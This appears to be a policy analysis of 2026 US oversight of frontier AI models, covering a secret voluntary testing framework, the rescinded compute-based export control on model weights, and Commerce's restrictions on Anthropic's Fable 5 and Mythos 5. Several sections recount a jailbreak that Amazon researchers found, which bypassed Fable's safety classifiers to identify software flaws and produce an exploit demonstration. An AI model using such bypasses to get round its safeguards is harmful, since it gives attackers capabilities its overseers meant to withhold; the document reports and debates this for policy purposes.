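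The company could decline at any of these points, and the order contains no penalty for doing so. Even so, Skadden's law firm note *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release dates should allow for the 30 days, and warns that the framework could become a foundation for more substantial oversight.

### Is the framework really voluntary?

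Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement anyway, because the order invokes no statute that would allow it, and that courts would quickly stop an attempt.

But the disclaimer applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves any authority that the law already gives a department. Commerce's powers under ECRA are such an authority, so the June letter to Anthropic did not conflict with the order, even though the letter required Anthropic to get a licence for a model it had already released. This does not settle whether ECRA allowed the letter. Anthropic could not have relied on the disclaimer in court anyway, because the order creates no rights enforceable against the government.

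Critics concluded early on that the programme was voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on June 26, argued that the order had really set up an involuntary system of preapproval. It noted that the government had forced Fable 5 off the market and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was apparently going only to a small set of American companies at the government's request. The Brennan Center (2026) had already suggested that the ban on foreign users of Fable 5 might preview how the administration would regulate AI. In August, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* also argued that the framework was not really voluntary.

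They are right about the pressure on developers. A company can refuse a request more easily when the official making it cannot punish a refusal, and after June 12 every developer knew that Commerce could impose a licence requirement by letter, effective immediately. The two events are weaker evidence about the framework, because both happened before the administration had finished it. They show that the government was willing to hold back a model without a settled test.

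By December, the idea that releases needed approval had become common. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that this would, in effect, formalise what the administration already does.

### The unpublished framework

A White House official confirmed on August 3 that the voluntary AI testing framework was final and that the administration would discuss it with industry the next day, but gave no details of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House did not release the document or the testing metrics, or say when companies would start using the framework (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

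The framework's secrecy soon drew complaints. In early September, Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported a lawsuit against federal agencies and criticism from the advocacy group Protect Democracy. A coalition of groups from the left and the right asked for the framework to be published. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that the large companies had read the rules while most open-source developers had not. This could make it harder for the framework to catch dangerous models, because a small developer that has never seen the criteria can't easily tell whether the government would want to examine its next model, and nobody can recall the weights once they are published.

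The framework was still secret on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it: which models it covered, who had access to it, and whether a developer in the programme could still share a model with a foreign government. If the framework restricts sharing with, say, British officials, it partly functions as an export control, but without any of the procedures in ECRA.

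Some secrecy about the test is reasonable, because developers could train for public tasks, and the tasks might reveal which weaknesses the NSA knows about. But these are weak reasons to hide who takes part or how a company can challenge a result.

A classified threshold is also hard to use in an export rule, because exporters can't compare a product with it. While the threshold stays classified, a result from the benchmark is much easier to use in an is-informed letter, which can name the product.

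### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its charter, adopted on October 15, gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting.

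So far the task force has mostly collected information. It asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk, covering cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the task force's vice chairs, is to build a system for developers to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get round a model's safeguards).

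Such reports could become important evidence for export decisions. A jailbreak was at the centre of the dispute over Fable 5, and a benchmark run before release would not include jailbreaks that users discover afterwards. But someone still has to find out what a reported jailbreak lets users get from the model, and no account of the task force's plans names CAISI or anyone else for that job.

The task force also oversees a pledge that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI made in September. The six companies promised internal controls, independent audits and a review by a board committee. By December, the White House's list had SpaceX in place of xAI. Trump called the pledge "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism.

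A timetable the White House published in December gives each company until December 31 to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

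These audits would add to the government's testing without replacing it. An auditor can check whether a company watches for dangerous capabilities and acts on what it finds, but the auditor works for the company and may never see the NSA's benchmark. The audit pledge and the CAISI agreements also involve different groups of companies. Microsoft has an agreement with CAISI but is not among the six companies that made the pledge, while Meta and Nvidia made the pledge but were not among the five developers with CAISI agreements in May.

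### The Energy Department and the intelligence agencies

The Department of Energy runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, so it is well placed to judge whether a model contains dangerous information about nuclear weapons. President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 assigned that subject to Energy, testing for cyber threats to the NSA, and voluntary testing with developers to CAISI's predecessor. Trump rescinded the memorandum in June 2026 and issued another, NSPM-11, which has a classified annex, according to the news site LeoDex's *Trump signs executive order to accelerate AI in military and intelligence*. Energy may still do this work, but Executive Order 14409 does not assign it any, and the threshold for a covered frontier model does not cover nuclear knowledge.

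The NSA is an intelligence agency, so its benchmark is in a sense intelligence work. Assessing what rival countries' developers can do is a more traditional job for the intelligence agencies, and most of that work stays secret. The order does not mention the Director of National Intelligence. Clayton's role in AI policy comes from the task force, and the office's role in export licensing comes from ECRA.

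### Who has a formal line to BIS?

The bodies that test models and the bodies with a say in export decisions overlap only in part.

| Body | What it assesses | Formal route into export decisions |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Cyber, biological and chemical risks, and safeguards | None under section 4817, the licensing rules or Executive Order 14409, though it is in the same department as BIS |
| NSA | Cyber capability, using the classified benchmark | Indirect, through the Defense Department |
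| CISA and the Treasury | Help to design the benchmark | None of their own, though the president can bring other agencies into the section 4817 process |
| Energy Department | No task under the order | Reviews licence applications and takes part in the section 4817 process |
| Director of National Intelligence | Threats, from intelligence | Must give the Secretary threat information on an identified emerging technology, on request |
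| Super Intelligence Force | Incident reports and company pledges | None announced |

CAISI and BIS both answer to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who could ask CAISI for a report and have BIS act on it the same day. But he doesn't have to, and nothing in section 4817 or the licensing rules requires BIS to explain why if it departs from CAISI's results.

The NSA has, in principle, a better route into export control decisions because it is part of the Defense Department, which could raise a benchmark result in a licence review or in discussions of a proposed 0Y521 listing. No rule requires Defense to do so. The order provides for sharing assessments with developers but does not mention sharing them with BIS.

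The published text of Executive Order 14409 therefore does not connect test results to export decisions. BIS can require an export licence for a model that has never crossed the threshold, and a model can become a covered frontier model without needing one. The unpublished framework or the classified annex to NSPM-11 might connect the two, but a developer outside the programme could not know. The formal routes in the table apply mainly to control lists and licence applications, whereas Commerce restricted Fable 5 by letter.

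## Why did the first rule on model weights use training compute?

Seventeen months before the letter to Anthropic, Commerce tried to control AI models with a published rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, came out on January 15, 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. Most of it concerned chips, but it also created an entry on the Commerce Control List, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of advanced AI models. Whether the entry covered a model depended mainly on how much computing went into training it, and no one had to test what the model could do.

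BIS chose to control model weights because a rival without them would need thousands of advanced chips and several months to train its own model, while a thief could instantly copy the weights to anywhere.

The rule cites the general powers in sections 4812 and 4813 as its legal authority, not section 4817. BIS consulted the Defense, Energy and State Departments and the intelligence agencies for about a year before issuing the rule, but asked for public comments only afterward. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of it.

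### What the entry covered

ECCN 4E091 covered the weights of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations, meaning single pieces of arithmetic such as a multiplication. The count included the main training run and any later training, such as fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model with a smaller set of examples. It did not include collecting and sorting the data.

The entry applied only to closed weights, those the developer has not published. A developer that could not get a licence to sell a copy of its model to a bank in Warsaw could therefore still publish the weights online, where anyone could download them, including Russian military intelligence. Few developers would have used this loophole, because a company can't charge much for weights it has already published. BIS accepted the loophole for the time being because it knew of no open-weight model above the threshold, and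 because small companies and safety researchers benefit from open weights.

Models trained abroad could fall under the entry too. BIS reasoned that nobody could train a model this large without advanced chips, and that many foreign developers used chips made with American technology. If a company in Abu Dhabi trained a closed model past 10^26 operations on chips subject to the EAR, the weights became subject to the EAR, and the company needed US permission to send them to another country. If it trained the model entirely on chips outside US jurisdiction, the weights did not become subject to the EAR.

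The rule put no new restrictions on hosted models. BIS wanted people around the world to keep using the most advanced models over the internet while the weights stayed in secure places.

### Who could receive the weights?

Exporting covered weights to any destination required a licence, but in many cases an exception removed the need to apply for one. The exception depended on a list of 19 places, including the United States, Canada, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom.

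Suppose the Denver company's model had taken more than 10^26 operations to train. The company could have sent the weights to the German electricity supplier without applying for a licence, as long as the supplier kept them in a facility that met BIS's security guidelines. An electricity supplier in Poland, which was not on the list, would have needed a licence, and BIS would have presumed that it should refuse one. A German supplier with a Polish parent company would have been in the same position as the Polish supplier. No company could have used the exception to store the weights in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

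The regulation applied a presumption of denial only to recipients with a headquarters or ultimate parent outside the listed places. BIS's explanation of the rule at one point describes the presumption as covering every application, but the regulation is what binds exporters.

The rule mostly exempted foreign employees. A company based in a listed place could let its permanent regular staff of any nationality work with the weights without a deemed-export licence. The June 2026 order to Anthropic had no such exemption.

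### Counting the operations

A developer can estimate the number of operations from how many weights the model has and how much data it learns from. Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

For each token, the model multiplies every weight by some number and adds the result to a running total. That makes two operations per weight. The training program then works out how to adjust the weights to improve the model's prediction, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations per weight. The total is six operations per weight for each token:

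operations = 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

The Bureau of Industry and Security derived the same formula in a technical note to the entry, using a very simple network as its example. The formula assumes that every token passes through every weight. For models that use only a fraction of their weights for each token, the developer would count only the weights in use.

Take a model with 400 billion weights and 42 trillion tokens of training data:

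6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4.2 × 10^13) = 1.01 × 10^26

This model is just over the threshold. For a second model trained on 41 trillion tokens, the total would be 0.98 × 10^26, and the developer could send the weights almost anywhere without a licence under this entry. The second model would have seen about 2% less text, and users would be very unlikely to notice a difference. Any numerical limit has this problem, including a pass mark on a hacking test, but it means a developer with a model near the threshold could avoid the control by stopping training slightly early.

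### Why BIS chose compute

BIS called the amount of computing used in training, or "compute", a "reasonable proxy for the performance of an AI model". It relied on research showing that performance depends largely on the number of weights and the amounts of data and compute. BIS expected that better measures might appear and promised to consider them.

One advantage of basing an export rule on training compute is that developers set a compute budget before they start training, so a company knows months in advance whether its next model will need a licence. It can then plan where to store the weights and which foreign customers to approach. With a capability test, the company finds out only after it has paid to train the model.

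A developer can also check a model against a compute threshold using only its own training records, without doing anything dangerous. To test whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent, testers have to ask it for that help, and someone with the right expertise has to judge the answers. Few companies could do this well, and the results would be dangerous to keep.

Two companies that apply the formula for training compute to the same training run should get about the same answer, which is harder to guarantee with a capability test. The feature list in the 2020 rule on satellite-imagery software had a similar advantage. In both cases, BIS made the rule clearer by using a proxy for what it was worried about.

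BIS gave two reasons for setting the threshold at 10^26 operations. Models below it were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers, so a control on them would not have worked. And government experts agreed that the next generation, trained with about 10^26 operations, would make it significantly easier to do things that threaten national security. This second reason was a forecast, and BIS did not cite a test in which a model of that size had done something that smaller ones could not.

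### How well does compute track capability?

According to BIS, researchers agree that more compute goes with better performance "given a fixed model architecture". If one company trains the same design twice, with ten times as much compute the second time, the second model will almost certainly be better. But export controls require comparing models from different companies with different designs, data and training methods, and the research BIS relied on provides much less evidence about those comparisons.

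#### Better algorithms

A developer with a training method that needs half as many operations for the same result could match the 42-trillion-token model with about 5 × 10^25 operations, well under the threshold. BIS knew about this problem. It attributed the lead of closed models over open ones partly to "proprietary algorithmic advances", which gave the developers of closed models more capability from the same computing resources.

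As methods improve, increasingly capable models fall below a fixed compute threshold. Developers also tend to spend more on compute each year, so more models that are ordinary for their time exceed it. BIS could correct both errors by changing the threshold, but someone would have to measure what models of different sizes can do to know where to set it.

#### Distillation

A developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one, which is called distillation. The small model gets some of the large model's ability without most of the training compute. For example, training a small model with 70 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes about 4.2 × 10^24 operations, or 4% of the threshold, even if training the large model took 3 × 10^26.

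BIS tried to deal with this in the counting rules. If more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by a single other model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add all the operations used to train it. The small model would then count as using more than 3 × 10^26 operations.

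This closes the most obvious gap but makes the compute figure a worse guide to performance. The small model would count as 4% of the threshold if the teacher's answers made up 9% of its training, and as more than three times the threshold if they made up 11%, although the two versions might be almost equally good.

The counting rule also works only if the developer knows how much compute went into the teacher. A company that trained both models would know this. But a company that distils a competitor's hosted model by sending it millions of questions may have no idea how much compute the competitor used. It would then lose the main advantage of a compute threshold, which is that a developer knows its model's compute total in advance.

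#### Extra computing at the time of use

The threshold counted only training compute, but a user can often get better results from the same weights by letting the model work longer or try more often. Suppose a model breaks into a network in one attempt out of ten. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has an 88% chance of getting in at least once.

A count of training operations cannot reflect the benefit of repeated attempts, because that depends on the user's computing power, not the developer's. The rule's limits on chip exports would have helped a little, since a buyer with fewer chips can run fewer attempts. But a hostile intelligence service could try 20 times to break into one important network without a huge data centre.

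#### Later fine-tuning

Fine-tuning counted towards the total, but its effect on a model depends little on how many operations it takes. A short fine-tuning run can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, while a much longer one on cookery books would not make it any more dangerous.

The rule's treatment of open-weight models shows how generous a compute limit can be. A company could train published weights further and keep the result private without the new model falling under ECCN 4E091, provided that the extra training stayed within a limit. The regulation set this limit at 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of a figure based on the best open-weight model, whichever was higher. (BIS's explanatory text gives 2 × 10^25.) For an open model with 400 billion weights, 2.5 × 10^25 operations is enough to train on more than 10 trillion additional tokens. A company could use far less than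 that to turn a general model into a specialist in breaking into computers.

#### Specialised models

The compute threshold could also miss BIS's own example of a dangerous model, one trained on chemical compounds or biological sequences and able to help non-experts design and produce weapons. Such a specialised model could be much smaller than a general-purpose one, so its training might never come near 10^26 operations.

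Despite these problems, compute is a reasonable way to decide which models officials should look at first. A model trained with 10^26 operations in early 2025 was very likely to be among the most capable in the world, and the threshold would have spared almost every other developer from having to consider the rule. But compute is a poor measure of which models are dangerous, and changing the threshold would be least able to fix the problems of distillation and extra computing at the time of use.

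### The capability comparison inside the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security still relied partly on capability. It said it would not control closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, because anyone who wanted to misuse such a model could download the open one instead. That is sensible, but it requires someone to decide which model is more powerful.

The regulation compared closed models with published ones indirectly, through training compute. The first step was to measure the capability of the most advanced published model by "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks". The second was to estimate how many operations it would take to train an equally capable model using the most efficient published methods. Any closed model trained with fewer operations than that was exempt.

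If the estimate were 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would be exempt, even though it was over the original threshold. The estimate could rise as open-weight models improved, but BIS did not want it to fall when training became more efficient, because it wanted companies to be able to rely on the exemption.

Because the exemption also used operations, it did not quite do what BIS intended. A company with unusually good secret methods might use 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model far better than any open one, and that model would be exempt. A company that wasted 4 × 10^26 operations on a model worse than the open one would still need a licence. The benchmarks were also a problem, because the open-weight model that was best on average might be strong in mathematics and weak at hacking. A closed model could then be exempt and still give foreign hackers help they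 could not get from any model they could download.

The regulation named CAISI, under its old name, and the Department of Energy as the agencies that would make the comparison. An exporter could classify its own model by relying on their technical opinions or on guidance from BIS, but it could not declare the model exempt based on its own benchmarks. If the agencies had published nothing useful, the exporter could ask BIS for a classification, and BIS would presumably have consulted the same experts.

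BIS's regulation did not name the benchmarks, explain how to combine the scores or set a deadline for the agencies to publish an opinion. But it gave CAISI a written role in deciding whether a model needed an export licence, a role CAISI otherwise lacks.

### Non-enforcement

The Trump administration dropped the rule before companies had to comply with it. On May 13, 2025, two days before the main deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) reported that Jeffrey Kessler had told enforcement officials not to enforce it. In the announcement, the bureau objected to the rule's burden on American companies and its treatment of dozens of countries as second-tier partners, but did not mention compute thresholds or model weights. The administration's decision is therefore very weak evidence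 about whether compute was a good measure.

BIS said that it would publish a regulation to formalise the rescission and issue a replacement later. A press release can't remove text from the Code of Federal Regulations, and the rescinding regulation did not appear for another 18 months.

In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the announcement was itself a rule. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send a new rule to Congress before it can take effect, and Congress can then vote to disapprove it. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), issued on May 12, concluded that Congress had nothing to review yet in the planned rescission because it was not final, but that the refusal to enforce was final and Commerce should have sent it to Congress.

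Commerce had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its discretion. Agencies can choose which cases to pursue, since they never have enough staff to pursue them all. But Commerce had told its staff to ignore the whole rule for everyone, which in practice removed the licence requirements. GAO was right to treat that as a change in policy rather than internal management.

The decision did not lead Commerce to start enforcing the rule. The law firm Pillsbury wrote after the decision that BIS had still not submitted the announcement to Congress or indicated whether it would.

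### Was the control still in force in June 2026?

ECCN 4E091 was still in the regulations when Commerce wrote to Anthropic on June 12, 2026, despite a year of non-enforcement. GAO had found a month earlier that the AI Diffusion Rule "remains legally in effect", and it cited the licence requirement for model weights as it stood in the regulations on April 17. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits*, a law firm's note on guidance that BIS issued on May 31, explains that the non-enforcement policy was not a formal rescission.

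The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the entry on November 19, 2026. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which mainly restricts Chinese companies' remote use of chips, formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and noted that BIS had never enforced it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rescission removed ECCN 4E091. Some of the AI Diffusion Rule's provisions on chips survived, including an exception for manufacturing.

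On June 12 the regulations still required a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with 10^26 or more operations, unless the comparison with open-weight models exempted it. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 seem likely to have met that description, since they were two of the most advanced models of 2026. If so, Commerce already had a published control on their weights and could have announced that it would start enforcing it.

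Commerce's letter went much further than the AI Diffusion Rule, the only published rule on the subject. The rule did not restrict hosted access, so it would have let foreign customers keep using Fable 5. It also exempted most of Anthropic's foreign employees, and it let American companies store weights in most other countries without a licence if the facility was secure enough. The rule's existence does not explain where Commerce got the power to go further.

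The entry also complicates Commerce's use of section 4817, which excludes technologies that existing rules already treat as critical. Anthropic could have argued that weights were no longer an emerging technology for the agencies to identify, because they were already on the Commerce Control List. Commerce could have replied that access to a hosted model differs from a copy of its weights, and that no existing rule covered access. This reply might have preserved the letter as it applied to customers, but Commerce would still have had to show that access can be an export at all.

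Other companies worried that the government could later penalise them for exports made while BIS was not enforcing the rule. Suppose an American developer stored a covered model's weights in Singapore in early 2026, in a data centre that did not meet BIS's security guidelines. The rule required the developer to get a licence, but BIS had publicly said that it would not enforce the requirement. Pillsbury noted that the government has five years to bring a case under ECRA, and advised companies to keep checking their exports of covered weights against the rule. A case seems very unlikely, since the developer could show that it relied on BIS's announcement. But the November rule did not remove the requirement retroactively, so a later administration could still investigate earlier exports.

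The summary of the November rule lists no new control on model weights. Since then, the developer of a closed model has had no training compute threshold on the control list to check its model against, and may not learn that it needs a licence until it receives a letter.

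## How was the control on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 imposed and lifted?

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, 2026, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic learned that it needed a licence. By the end of the month, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had sent the company three letters. The first imposed the requirement, the second eased it for Mythos 5, and the third withdrew it. Most public information about the evidence behind the letters comes from Anthropic, unnamed officials and a House hearing in July.

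### June 9: one model in two versions

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme for organisations that use the model to find and fix security holes. Fable 5 was for the general public. If a Fable user asks for help with hacking, small AI systems called classifiers are supposed to block the request, which then goes to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

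Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so someone who got slightly past them would usually receive only harmless help. But Uren (2026) points out in *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence* that a "universal jailbreak", a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden help, would give anyone with a Fable account the abilities of Mythos 5.

Before the release, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent a total of thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards. Anthropic reported that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, though it expected someone eventually would.

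Accounts differ on how American officials responded to the results. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved the release. Another source close to the company said only that Anthropic had given notice several times and nobody had objected. An official cited by Uren said that the administration had asked Anthropic to delay and that the company had declined. Different officials may have told Anthropic different things. The testing framework under Executive Order 14409 did not exist yet, so no agency was responsible for giving a single answer.

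Some officials were already worried about who had access to the version of Mythos Anthropic released in April. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. The NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out, according to Washington Post reporting summarised in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

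In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House said it had first threatened Anthropic with export controls over a foreign telecommunications firm's access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had cut off the firm without any such threat.

### June 11: the report from Amazon

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and was an early member of Project Glasswing. Amazon's researchers found a way of prompting Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

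Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy also told Bessent that the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from Anthropic's competitors, were a concern.

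At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Axios does not name them or report what they had found. If any had separate evidence against Fable, the case for acting quickly was stronger than the Amazon report alone made it. But they may only have been passing on the same news.

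### June 12: ninety minutes, then a letter

Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without giving details.

David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, gave a different account on X that weekend. He wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or remove the model, and that "Dario refused", according to the Miami Herald. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had not refused to resolve the issue.

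These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic thought the problem was minor and would not withdraw the product that afternoon, which an official could fairly call a refusal. But Anthropic could not realistically have fixed the problem within 90 minutes. It had to train a new classifier, and did not satisfy the government until the end of the month.

Lutnick, acting on Trump's instructions, phoned Amodei to warn that a letter was coming. The letter required a licence before any export or transfer of Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the Bloomberg text in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). It also threatened criminal and civil penalties.

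Bloomberg reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions, while Reuters reported that he cited in the letter a risk of diversion to military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern. Both reports can be true if Lutnick stated the risk in the regulation's terms and left out the facts behind it. Anthropic said the letter contained no specifics and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

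After reading the letter, Amodei realised that the models would have to go offline for everyone and called Lutnick back. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). By about 10 p.m. nobody could use Fable. A complete shutdown would serve the stated purpose, because foreign spies can open accounts under American names, but it also took the model away from American hospitals and banks.

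### What had the government evaluated by then?

At a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing on July 14, Rep. Pramila Jayapal asked Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, whether Jassy's warning had led to the letter. The hearing was about the bureau's budget, and Kessler's prepared statement (Kessler 2026, in *FY27 BIS Budget*) does not mention Anthropic.

Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had contacted the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," Kessler said, according to S&P Global, but on "our evaluation of the risks" from the model's "dissemination". When Jayapal asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said that CAISI handles assessments and that the government makes "its own independent assessments" of frontier models.

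These answers identify the body responsible for assessments but don't show that it had assessed this jailbreak before Lutnick signed the letter. The other evidence on timing is vague. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it was clear the issue needed attention, which could mean Friday morning or the following week. Only about a day passed between Jassy's call to Bessent and the letter, which is long enough to repeat a documented jailbreak and see whether it works, but not to study carefully how much it would help an attacker who already had other models.

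Kessler may have meant something broader than the jailbreak. The government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the release and had suspicions about the Korean company, and an evaluation of "dissemination" could well include both. The letter's stated ground was diversion, which is about who gets hold of an item, so the Korean episode fits it better than Amazon's report does. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also describes a worry that China could copy the model through distillation. But the government knew about all of this on June 9 and did not stop the release. The new information on June 11 and 12 was the jailbreak, so the warnings from Amazon and the other companies probably mattered more than Kessler's answer suggests.

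Kessler also confirmed that the letter had not gone through interagency review and said that none was required. That claim is easier to defend for the letter's military-intelligence ground than for its other ground, section 4817.

BIS may want more technical staff of its own. The budget request that Kessler was defending included 38 new positions in its licensing unit for engineers and other experts, who would carry out technical assessments and make licensing determinations to support enforcement. The statement does not set any of these positions aside for AI models.

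*Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that Kessler described the restrictions on Anthropic as a step towards public, industry-wide rules for evaluating frontier models. Asked whether the administration would set such rules, Kessler said, "I think that’s going to happen."

### How dangerous was the bypass?

Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" (quoted in Rozenshtein). According to officials, a trusted partner had found a serious vulnerability, and Anthropic dismissed it. One official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that another official blamed the company's "recklessness".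 Officials also complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the June executive order, although the order's framework was voluntary and the agencies had not yet written it.

To justify singling out Anthropic, one official told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. On this view, a gap in Fable's safeguards is worse than the same gap in a weaker model's because it exposes greater capabilities.

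Anthropic replied on June 12 that the flaws Fable had found after the bypass were minor, already known and ones that other public models could find. On June 30 it published a comparison showing that many less capable models could find the flaws described in Amazon's report. These models included Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

Anthropic reported that every model it tested could produce the same single exploit demonstration as Fable, and it named eight: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and Kimi K2.7. Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, cheap models, so if the result is right, a hacker on a modest budget could easily have afforded to produce the demonstration.

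The company ran this test itself and had a large financial stake in the result. Its announcement doesn't give the prompts, the number of attempts or how much help each model received. Finding a flaw is much easier when someone has pointed to the right file. Because the flaws were already known, some of the models' training data might have included descriptions of them.

Anthropic's tests also did not fully address officials' fear that a technique that bypassed the classifiers for low-risk requests might also work for dangerous ones. Anthropic says it does not. According to the company, the technique reached only the probably harmless requests that the classifiers were set to block as an extra margin, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak by June 30.

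Some outsiders agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. In a letter on June 14, cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions, writing that they saw no "real risk to justify" the action. Reuters reported more than 80 signatures, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reported more than a hundred. Many of the signatories' companies use such models for defence, so they have relevant experience and also a reason to want the models back.

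Anthropic has the stronger argument about Amazon's particular findings, because it named the models and the results, and anyone with the report can repeat the test on those models. The officials' worry about what else the technique might unlock was reasonable for a model this good at hacking. It justified further investigation, but they had not shown that the danger was real.

### June 18: questions from Congress

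Reps. Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu sent Lutnick 12 questions on June 18 and asked for a response by June 26. In the letter, which Liccardo's office published, they asked about the technical evidence, the treatment of other models, and how Commerce had handled Anthropic. On the last point, they asked when officials had first raised their concerns, whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem, what criteria Commerce would use to lift the requirement, and who would decide. They also asked whether other developers had received similar letters from Commerce or should expect them.

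Kessler's testimony addressed a few of these points, mainly by referring questions about evidence to CAISI. The closest thing to an answer on equal treatment is the unnamed official's remark to Axios about the bar that Mythos had set. The remark included no test or score, so another developer could not use it to tell how its own model compares.

After House members had questioned Commerce, five senators sent Lutnick and other officials a letter on August 3, available on the U.S. Senate's website (2026). It requested the standards the government uses, each agency's role, and the criteria for imposing or lifting restrictions. The senators also asked how officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a capability that creates unacceptable risk.

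### Two weeks of talks

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, and met Commerce Department officials the next day. Many other parts of the government joined the technical discussions, including the NSA, the Treasury, the National Cyber Director and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

The talks stalled at first. According to Herrera and Nolan, press accounts reported that officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many AI security experts say no developer knows how to build those. By June 18, Politico was reporting a possible deal that included a joint framework for judging which jailbreaks are dangerous. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued the government the following week.

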